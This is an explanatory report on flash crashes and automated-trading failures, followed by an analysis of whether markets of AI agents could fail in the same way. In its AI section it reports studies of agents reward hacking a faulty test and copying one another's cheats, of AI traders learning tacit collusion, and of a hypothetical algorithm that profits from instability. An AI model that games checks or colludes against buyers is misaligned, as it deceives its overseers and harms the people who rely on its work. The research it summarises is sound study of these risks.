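The Bank of England's AI Consortium brings together people from banks, technology companies and universities to discuss AI in British finance. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members discussed on 9 February 2026 how AI agents may shorten decision times in ways that challenge kill switches, which stop one participant's system, and circuit breakers, which automatically pause or slow a market. Members also thought that keeping a person involved in decisions could become harder as firms move agents from the back office into markets.

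Some members asked whether any of this was new compared with ordinary algorithmic trading. Others replied that AI systems can respond differently to the same situation and operate on a different scale. There was also concern that a kill switch could do harm, such as by blocking payments across the financial system. A supervisor who worries about that may hesitate to use it, which makes the response even slower.

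By the June meeting, members were distinguishing between two speeds of contagion, according to the Bank of England's minutes. An outage at a shared provider could spread trouble between firms within minutes, while correlated errors could build up slowly and become apparent only when someone compares several firms. The minutes record members' opinions, not the Bank's policy, and contain no measurements of decision times.

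Slow errors can be just as expensive because the supervision lag is much longer. A fault that loses $0.50 a minute but goes unnoticed for 90 days costs $64,800, more than five times the loss from the steady fleet making 40 deals a second. A faster kill switch would hardly reduce that loss, since nearly all of the lag passes before anyone notices the fault.

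## Flash crashes and other failures of automated trading

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that soon largely reverses. There is no agreed minimum speed or depth. The best-known example, in US markets on 6 May 2010, took a little over half an hour from start to recovery, while the mini flash crashes that Johnson and colleagues counted lasted about a second.

A flash crash happens when somebody tries to sell so much of an asset so quickly that the available buyers won't take it all near the current price. The asset's value has hardly changed, whereas in an ordinary crash prices stay down because traders have learned something that makes the asset worth less to them. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes a theory of how this can happen without any bad news. Standing ready to buy at all times costs market makers money, so they keep only enough capacity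 for ordinary imbalances. When a much larger sale arrives, the price has to drop until it attracts other buyers.

A fault at a single firm can move the prices of the shares it trades, but the firm itself bears most of the loss. In a trading outage, orders cannot reach the exchange or the exchange cannot match them. Traders are harmed because they cannot trade, regardless of how prices move elsewhere. These failures can overlap, for example when an exchange freezes during a crash.

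### 6 May 2010

Traders were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth roughly $55,000. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, published a joint report later that year. Kirilenko and colleagues quote its account of the afternoon, in Eastern time:

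- **2:32 pm:** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it already owns. The program aims to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price and however long the sale takes.
- **2:32 to 2:45:** The program sells about 35,000 contracts. The buyers include fast traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs, who buy the futures and sell the matching shares. This carries the selling pressure into the stock market.
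- **2:45:28:** Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain in the order book, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33:** Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise.
- **2:40 to 3:00:** More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.
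- **3:08:** The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the fall, and most shares again trade at sensible prices.

The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and ended the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The 9% rule created a feedback loop because trading volume includes trades between fast traders. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program aims to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000 a minute, the program raises its sales to 3,600 a minute, even though no new investor has arrived. Kyle calls this the "hot potato" effect in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. He concludes that it sped up the program's selling and probably increased its effect on the price.

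On the three previous days, an average of about 5,900 contracts had traded each minute. At that volume, a 9% share would have been about 530 contracts a minute, and selling 35,000 would have taken more than an hour. The program sold them in about 13 minutes. The hot potato effect does not explain all of the difference, because trading was heavy throughout 6 May.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but never held a large position, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

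The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. As prices fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Kyle therefore argues that the high-frequency traders held too few contracts to have caused or prevented the crash.

The high-frequency traders also did not start behaving differently when the price fell. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how these traders' holdings changed from second to second as prices moved, and tested whether this relationship was different during the fall. Only one of the many differences they tested for this group was statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce. The slower market makers did change their behaviour, and the official report found that fewer of them were active during parts of the crash.

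But the fast traders' normal behaviour, which included selling just before the price fell, could still make a fall worse. On the three ordinary days, they made about 34% of all sales that accepted an existing offer to buy, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the highest offer to buy dropped. On 6 May they slowed the fall by buying in the first minutes, then quickly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further.

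### Who was to blame

The data company Nanex disputes the official account of the sell program. It argues that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less direct pressure on the price. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. Kirilenko and colleagues cite both sides. Even if Nanex were right, offering so many contracts for sale could have discouraged buyers.

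A second dispute concerns Navinder Sarao, a British trader whom American authorities charged in 2015. Sarao had been spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that other traders would see more selling interest than existed. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The authorities said his large sell orders had contributed to the imbalance in the E-mini order book on 6 May. However, Sarao used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and he had switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall. His orders may have made an already thin market thinner, but they are not enough to explain the crash.

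Chilton concluded in 2010 that there was "no one culprit", and that still seems the best reading. A sale of this size would probably have done less damage if made more slowly or in a calmer market.

CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, defended its market by comparing the E-mini with a large fund that follows the same index. Around 2:45 to 2:50, the E-mini's price range within a minute was at times only a fifth of the fund's. CME Group took this as evidence that the futures order book was much deeper. But that period begins almost exactly when the pause ended the fall in futures, so the comparison does not rule out a nearly empty futures order book at 2:45:28.

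During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though a single event cannot prove that buyers would have stayed away without it.

Individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Many of the sell orders came from small investors' stop-loss instructions, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a set level. Each sale could push the price down to the next investor's level. According to SEC testimony, the exchanges later cancelled trades in 286 securities that were made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last earlier price. A sale at 55% below that price was not cancelled. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares, which were severely tested on 24 August 2015.

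### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a fault at the American broker Knight Capital caused a loss of more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg, a function in the router, originally had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

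In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers in Knight's order router but missed the last one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

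The first warnings came almost an hour and a half before the fault reached the market. From 8:01 am, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and employees did not generally read them when they arrived.

When trading opened at 9:30, the eighth server received orders carrying the flag and started Power Peg. Because the counter was gone, it kept sending orders to the exchanges long after each customer's order had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

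Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building but could not quickly tell where it came from. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made matters worse, because orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg too.

When the orders stopped, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. In 37 of the 154 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some other traders got worse prices as a result and others got better ones, but Knight bore the cost of closing its unwanted positions.

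The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit. If the unwanted positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed that limit within the first second. But nothing connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight's monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

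Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set real prices, a mistake that cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether other systems could send faulty orders. It paid a $12 million penalty over the 2012 failure, in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets, according to the SEC (2013).

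### A book for $23.7 million

Two simple programs can drive a price to an absurd level even when each does what its owner intended. In 2011, someone in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at more than $1.7 million and $2.1 million. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen checked the page repeatedly and worked out how the two sellers were setting their prices.

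Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook's price rose to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook needed a margin because it did not own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in.

If profnath's price is *p*, one full round works like this:

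1. Bordeebook's price becomes 1.270589 × *p*.
2. Profnath's next price is 0.9983 × 1.270589 × *p*, or about 1.268 × *p*.

Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, so they slightly more than doubled every three rounds. The peak came on 18 April, when bordeebook's price reached $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's fell to $134.97. If the loop began with bordeebook's price near $135, it would have needed about 51 rounds, or a little over seven weeks, to reach the peak.

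Prices grow without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, the product is 0.9801 and their prices halve in about 35 rounds. At one round a day, someone has about five weeks to notice before prices halve, compared with about 35 seconds at one round a second.

Unlike a flash crash, the book's price spiral was upward and took weeks. Eisen does not report that anyone bought a copy, and a reader could still get a used one for about $35. Neither program had a maximum price, and a ceiling of even $1,000 would have ended the spiral early.

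### 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency markets never close, and no common circuit breaker covers the many exchanges on which the same coin trades. On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports, according to the data company CoinGecko. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, the largest single-day total on record. Bitcoin fell from $121,000 to $107,000, and several smaller coins fell further, according to CoinMarketCap's *October Crypto Crash Left Market Makers Holding Coins, BitMEX Reports*.

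Most of these positions were in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and have no expiry date. A trader might put up $1,000 as collateral and hold a position worth $10,000. A 10% fall would wipe out the collateral, so the exchange sells the position somewhat earlier, say after a 9% fall. This forced sale, called a liquidation, can push the price down far enough to trigger the next trader's liquidation, much as stop-loss orders set off further selling in 2010.

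FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* blames the crash on a spiral of this kind. Many traders had used one pool of collateral for all their positions, so a loss on a weak coin could force the sale of others. Exchanges could liquidate positions before the owners could react, and frozen interfaces kept some traders from adjusting their positions or moving money between exchanges.

### Was it a chain reaction?

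The exchange Hyperliquid keeps a public record of forced trades, which makes it possible to test this explanation. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used it to estimate the branching ratio, meaning the dollars of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling sets off:

branching ratio = relative price fall per dollar sold × dollars of forced selling per unit of relative price fall.

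For the most intense half hour, from 20:50 to 21:20 UTC, the estimates imply that selling $100 million lowered the price by about 0.33%, and that a fall of this size forced about $19.5 million of further sales. The ratio was therefore 0.195. Those sales would in turn have forced about $3.8 million more, and so on. Adding up the whole chain gives

$100 million ÷ (1 − 0.195) ≈ $124 million.

At a ratio of 1 or more, the chain of liquidations would have continued until no positions were left, but on Hyperliquid the ratio stayed below 0.2 throughout. Once the crash began, about 88% of the forced selling came in the first 30 minutes. Garcia Seuma concludes that the crash was mainly a sudden sweep, in which an outside shock pushed the price through many traders' liquidation levels at once.

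The study also calculates a ratio of 0.122 by comparing the $644 million of forced sales on the order book in that half hour with the total of $733 million by the following midday. This is weaker evidence because it counts all the forced sales in that first half hour as the initial shock, including any already caused by a chain reaction.

The ratio is also low partly because of Hyperliquid's own rules. Its backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions, absorbed 63% of the forced selling, which therefore never reached the order book. In the worst minute, 21:19, the exchange force-sold $641 million of positions, and the backstop took $576 million of them. Exchanges without a backstop might have had stronger chain reactions, as Garcia Seuma predicts, but nobody has measured this. The ratio also doesn't capture a loop between exchanges, in which selling on one lowers the price on another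 and forces sales there. *Autodeleveraging* (2025), which reconstructs the same event, cautions that the public data leave out parts of Hyperliquid's settlement and internal accounting.

### Buyers disappear

Liquidity nevertheless collapsed. On Hyperliquid, the gap between the prices for sizeable purchases and sales averaged three to nine times its usual level across six major contracts. Late in the evening, a sale of the same size would have moved the price about 70 times as far as in the first half hour, but by then few positions remained to liquidate.

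Hyperliquid also resorted to auto-deleveraging, in which an exchange closes traders' profitable positions to cover losses that other traders cannot pay. It did this to many accounts within five minutes, and the day's total came to about $2.05 billion, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026).

Auto-deleveraging protects the exchange but can harm the traders who supply liquidity. A market maker may own $1 million of a coin and hedge it with futures that gain $1 million if the coin's price falls to zero. If the exchange closes the futures, the market maker still has the coin but no protection against a fall in its price, and so has reason to sell it or stop buying. CoinMarketCap, citing the exchange BitMEX, reports that the crash left market makers holding unhedged coins.

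On Binance, the largest exchange, some forced sales met only very old buy orders. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports Binance's explanation that limit orders placed years earlier contributed to some of the steepest falls, for example in the token ATOM. With newer buyers gone, the next available price could be one set years before.

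Binance's part in the crash is disputed. USDe, a token meant to stay at $1, fell to $0.65 on the exchange, and traders who had used it as collateral lost positions. According to Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, the wider market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, whereas the severe fall in USDe and two other assets came after 21:36. If so, USDe did not start the crash. The timing of the forced sales on Hyperliquid fits this account. But Binance paid $283 million to users harmed by the fall in these assets, so the fall clearly caused further liquidations.

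Two days after the crash, Binance acknowledged "technical issues" that had contributed to losses, and later offered customers another $300 million in compensation (Bloomberg, *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff*, 2025). Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusation that Binance was responsible for the crash "far-fetched" (Bloomberg, *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations*, 2026).

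Whether this was a flash crash depends on the asset. USDe recovered quickly, so its fall on Binance fits the definition well. Bitcoin had still not regained its earlier peak nearly four months later, so its fall looks more like an ordinary crash that began very fast.

### Four ingredients

Four conditions recur in these failures, though not every failure has all four. First, a program's action changes a price or volume that programs then react to, creating a feedback loop. Second, counterparties withdraw or reach the limit of what they will hold. Third, a shared trigger, such as a similar stop-loss level, makes many participants act at the same time. Fourth, the limit that should stop the trading is missing, takes effect too late, or lacks the power to do so.

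| | Feedback loop | Vanishing counterparties | Shared trigger | No limit that binds in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | Yes, through volume and stop-loss orders | Yes | Yes, stop-loss orders | Yes in shares; futures had a pause, but only after 13 minutes |
| Knight Capital | No | No | Only inside the firm | Yes |
| The $23.7 million book | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 10 October 2025 | Weak on Hyperliquid, unknown elsewhere | Yes | Yes, the tariff news and liquidation levels | Partly; Hyperliquid had a backstop, but no pause covered all exchanges |

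Knight's faulty server sent orders without reacting to prices, and there were always enough counterparties for its four million trades. Most of the damage stayed within one firm, but the case shows that a loss can be enormous without a feedback loop. The book's price came from a pure feedback loop, yet it caused almost no loss because no other sellers copied the price and nobody had to buy.

In the market-wide crashes of 2010 and October 2025, a shared trigger coincided with a loss of counterparties. In 2025 this combination seems to have done more damage than the loop of sales setting off more sales, at least on Hyperliquid. No comparable measurement of how much selling each sale set off exists for 2010, so the relative importance of the sell program, the hot potato effect and the stop-loss orders is uncertain.

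A missing or late limit is the only factor that appears, at least in part, in all four cases. Knight's $2 million ceiling was not enough because it depended on employees remembering it, whereas the futures exchange's safeguard was built into the order-matching system and stopped trading automatically.

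## Whether markets of AI agents could crash in the same way

The crashes of 2010 and October 2025 suggest an argument that markets of AI agents could fail in a similar way. It has four premises:

1. Agents' actions feed back on one another, so one agent's deal changes what others do next.
2. Agents respond alike to the same event.
3. Harm builds up faster than people can stop it.
4. Losses spread beyond the market, to people who never traded in it.

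A small disturbance can grow when AI agents respond to it in similar ways and their responses feed back into the market. Slow supervision lets it continue, and if the losses spread, they harm the public as well as the traders.

The risk of a similar crash depends largely on what the agents trade. An agent with a Robinhood account buys shares on the exchanges where prices crashed in 2010, while an agent on OKX AI buys a translation or a data lookup. Most of the experiments simulate markets for financial assets, so their results apply only partly to services.

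### How one agent's conduct changes another's

On an exchange, agents affect one another through the price. Wang and Saxena recorded how three language models trade a single position, then let hundreds of agents that decide the same way trade in a simulated stock market. A shock the size of the 2010 crash lowered the price by 9.2%, and by 17.3% with 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall. These agents sold because the price was falling, not because anyone had attacked or misled them, and their sales made it fall further, as stop-loss orders did in 2010.

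Agents that buy services rarely watch a common price, but they may copy one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so a correct program failed. The agent could report the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code that produced the answer the test expected.

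When agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing one in the record.

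Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so some of the early cheating must have started elsewhere.

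A programming team differs from a market. Vaid's agents had a strong reason to copy one another, because no honest program could pass, and competing sellers do not normally see one another's work. The spread of cheating also had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

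But markets for agents' work also rely on automatic checks and public records. Suppose an evaluator checks only that a translation has the right number of pages and the right figures, and an agent gets paid for nonsense that passes both checks. If other agents can see the accepted job, the trick could spread as it did in Vaid's teams, and rejecting later copies might not stop it. Ling and colleagues found almost no chains of agents hiring one another, so for now there are few links along which anything could spread.

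### Agents that ignore the crowd

The evidence on whether agents respond alike seems contradictory, partly because similar behaviour can arise in two ways. Agents may copy one another, or they may reach the same decision separately because they share training, instructions or news.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether AI traders copy one another. They repeated an experiment other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London, using four language models instead of people. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders act in turn, and each sees the earlier trades, a price that adjusts to them, and a private hint, white or blue, that is right 70% of the time. Based on the hint alone, the asset's expected value is 70 after a white hint (0.7 × 100) and 30 after a blue one. A trader herds when it ignores its own hint and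 does what most earlier traders did.

The models did not herd in either of two versions of the game. In one, following the hint was always best, and the models did so in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the other, the price adjusted so slowly that copying earlier traders was sometimes more profitable. The models followed their hints in 97% of decisions in that version, compared with 51% for the professionals.

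In nearly two-thirds of decisions, according to their stated reasoning, the models valued the asset from the hint alone and ignored what earlier trades revealed. For example, after four sales in a row had helped push the price down to 15.52, one agent with a blue hint bought because it valued the asset at 30.

When Hansen and Lee told the models exactly when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version. Asking them only to act as a professional trader who maximises the firm's profit changed little. A trading firm could therefore overcome the models' reluctance to herd, but only if it knew when herding was profitable, which is much harder to know in a real market.

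Another test showed how agents can make the same mistake without copying one another. Hansen and Lee changed the hints so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, reversing the usual convention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, was unaffected. If a thousand traders had relied on the older model, they would all have made the same error.

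*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models produce price bubbles in a well-known laboratory market where people reliably do. Traders hold cash, which earns 5% interest per period, and shares, which pay either 0.4 or 1 per period with equal probability. After 30 periods, each share is redeemed for 14. A share is worth 14 throughout because its average payment of 0.7 is 5% of 14. In each market, 20 copies of one model traded with one another. The typical gaps below are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Henning and colleagues report.

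| Traders | Typical gap between price and value | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Price stayed near 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Price stayed near 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Price fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a crash |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble, then a crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Price rose steadily without a crash |
| People, average of 19 markets | 20.7 | Large bubbles |

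Even the worst model kept prices much closer to value than people did. But one of the three markets that mixed all six models produced a bubble, so the result is less reassuring for markets with several kinds of agent. The game is also unusually simple, since a trader can work out the right price from the instructions and no news arrives. Henning and colleagues found that the models' strategies varied less than people's, which did no harm in this game because the shared strategy was mostly a good one.

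### Agents that make the same mistakes

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the shared judgement is wrong. It splits each agent's order into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. In a large crowd, unrelated remainders cancel out because some agents buy a little too much and others too little, but related remainders do not cancel completely.

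Suppose the remainders of *N* agents each have variance σ², a measure of their typical size, and the average correlation between pairs of them is ρ.

1. The variance of their sum is *N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ², with a contribution from each agent and from each pair.
2. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of their average.
3. Rearranged, that is (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *N* + ρσ².

As more agents join, the part divided by *N* shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. In the data that Ross and colleagues collected, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010. Averaging eight unrelated agents would reduce the variance to about 0.003, but averaging eight of the agents in this data would reduce it only to about 0.011. However many of them trade, their average is no more reliable than that of about two independent traders. Wang and Saxena cite a similar result from a prediction market, where ten forecasters built on language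 models were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

Ross and colleagues measured the correlation by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the asset's value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. Pairs of models that did better on general tests had more similar remainders. Coming from the same company had no significant effect on how similar two models' remainders were, so buying agents from several suppliers may not make a market much more diverse.

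The trend rests on little data, since the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The most capable model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the trend is untested for newer models. A remainder is also not always a mistake, because two good models that weigh an analyst's opinion in the same sensible way count as correlated.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As models replaced random traders, the price followed the value more closely. When every trader was a model, the gap between price and value averaged 1.33 to 2.10, depending on the model.

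In another version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The gap then grew as more models joined, reaching five to seven times the level with random traders alone. After the value rose, the agents should have bought, but they followed the comments and sold. The share of their orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with the false ones, depending on the model. The test was harsh, because the comments were unanimous and told agents to trade on the lower estimate.

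These results do not really contradict the earlier ones. Hansen and Lee gave each trader separate information, and Henning and colleagues told everyone the truth, so the models in those experiments had little opportunity to follow the same false report. When models have the same information, their similarity makes the market more accurate if the information is true and less accurate if it is false.

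Wang and Saxena's tests with false news support the same conclusion. All three of their models sold their whole position after reading one fake headline, and did the same after reading the fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In the simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents.

Traders believed hoaxes before language models were involved, and one such hoax made Emulex's shares fall in 2000. The number 400 also depends on the size of the simulated market. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts sold $1,000 of the same asset at once, the total of $150 million would be less than 4% of the order that preceded the 2010 crash in one of the world's busiest markets. In a small company's shares, sales of that size could easily exceed demand.

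Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a reason to expect trading models to become more similar over time. He argued in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) that money flows to whichever model performs best, until firms have little reason to fund alternatives. People's limited ability to process information keeps a market diverse, because each trader notices different things. Hall said that new AI models might first increase diversity and only later reduce it, and he called his view an intuition.

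Central banks are now testing whether this could happen. In April 2026, the Bank of England told lawmakers that it was working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI agents in trading, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In one such effort, *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. They are using it to compare portfolio managers based on language models with ones that follow fixed rules, to see what makes their decisions more or less correlated. In June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results.

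Agents that buy services also respond alike in some ways. The shopping and booking agents described earlier often favoured the first offer to arrive or the first option on a page. Such habits can send many buyers to one seller even when none of them has read false news.

### Collusion without an agreement

Agents may also act together because it is profitable. Hansen and Lee distinguish herding, which is uncoordinated imitation, from collusion, in which traders coordinate to earn more than they could by competing. Economists call it tacit collusion when traders do this without an agreement.

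Suppose two translation agents, each with costs of $4 per job, split 100 jobs a day equally. If both charge $7, each makes $150 a day. If one cuts its price to $6.50 and takes all the jobs, it makes $250. But if its rival responds by cutting too, and both end up at $4.50, each makes only $25 a day. The first agent has then gained $100 on one day and loses $125 on every day that follows. Two agents that learn this from experience may both keep charging $7 without exchanging messages or being programmed to collude, and buyers would pay more than if the agents competed.

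Dou, Goldstein and Ji found this kind of behaviour in a simulated financial market. Hall's speech summarises their experiment, in which AI traders with private information learned to maximise their profits over many rounds. In some conditions, they earned almost as much as a cartel would have. When prices contained little random noise, the traders held back and used a price move as the signal to stop cooperating. In noisier markets, they learned to trade too cautiously. In both cases, prices carried less information about the asset's value and the market became less liquid.

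The traders in that experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from repeated rewards. A language model that buys one translation from a stranger has no such history. But sellers in the same catalogue can see one another's posted prices every day, and lasting identities let them recognise their rivals, so markets for services offer some of the conditions for tacit collusion.

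Collusion could make a crash more likely in two ways, even though it normally keeps prices high. First, it could make the market less liquid, leaving fewer buyers to absorb a large sale. Second, if agents treat a low price as the signal to compete, one accidental discount could cut the price of a translation from $7 to $4.50 almost at once, though buyers would benefit.

Hall also described a hypothetical algorithm that learns it can make the most money when markets are unstable, which gives it an incentive to make shocks worse. In 2024, Hall said that nothing of the kind was visible in markets. By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

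### Can people stop it, and who else gets hurt?

There is strong reason to think that when many agents act at once, they can do harm faster than supervisors can respond, even if each agent is slow. In Wang and Saxena's fake-headline runs, all the sell orders arrived within one decision cycle because every agent had read the same headline. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs.

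Wang and Saxena also examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of those programs enforces a loss limit or position limit outside the model. However, none of the seven can send a real order, and a broker that connects such an agent to a market can add its own limits. It matters more whether brokers do so, which we cannot learn from these designs.

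When agents buy services, a prepaid budget caps the loss even without a supervisor. Supervision still matters for harms that a budget does not measure, such as thousands of agents blocking a service that other people need.

The hardest premise to establish is that harm would spread beyond the market. Knight Capital bore most of the loss from its software fault, and a crash like the one in October 2025 can ruin many traders without harming the wider financial system.

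In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, the reporter Commons wrote in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Thirteen months later, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) expressed more concern, saying that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and the interactions between them. AI is making cyber attacks and operational failures a more prominent threat to financial stability, and firms' reliance on the same technologies and providers is making the system more interconnected.

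The Financial Policy Committee still sees only limited use of agents in the most important financial functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It is mainly concerned about what happens as that use grows. For example, agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent does what its owner intended.

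Suppose 100,000 customers of one bank tell their agents to move their savings if the bank looks unsafe. A worrying report appears, and within minutes each agent transfers £5,000 elsewhere, so the bank loses £500 million in deposits. No agent has broken its mandate, and the report may be false. If the bank has to sell assets quickly to pay for the withdrawals, the losses reach people who have never used an agent. Such a run would harm the public more directly than a failure in a market for translations. It depends on banks giving agents access to accounts, and Business Quarter reports that some have restricted it.

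### What a market for services lacks

A flash crash needs people or programs that own something and want to sell it. The consulting firm in the earlier example buys a translation for $6 and uses it. If the same job costs $3 the next day, the firm has paid more than it needed to, but it has no asset to sell. A falling price therefore makes the service more attractive to buyers and does not set off further sales.

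Credit made the October 2025 crash worse by forcing sales as prices fell, but agents mostly pay for services in advance or from a fixed budget. An agent that runs out of money stops buying, and nobody forces it to sell what it has already bought.

Translations also have no single price whose fall could trigger thousands of orders. A faulty pricing program can still produce an absurd price, as happened with the $23.7 million book, but buyers can go to another seller.

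Finally, the sums are tiny. Ling and colleagues counted at most about $72,000 a day in independent x402 trade on Base, while Knight Capital lost more than that every half-second, on average, for 45 minutes.

These differences make a flash crash in today's markets for agents' services very unlikely, but they are weaker for some products. An hour of computing time on a standard chip is much the same from any supplier, and a buyer could resell it. The dollar tokens in agents' wallets are also financial assets. If the main token lost value, as USDe briefly did on Binance, agents' budgets everywhere would shrink at the same time.

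### Failures that leave prices alone

A market can fail its users even when no prices change. The cases below are hypothetical, but each follows from rules or habits that already exist.

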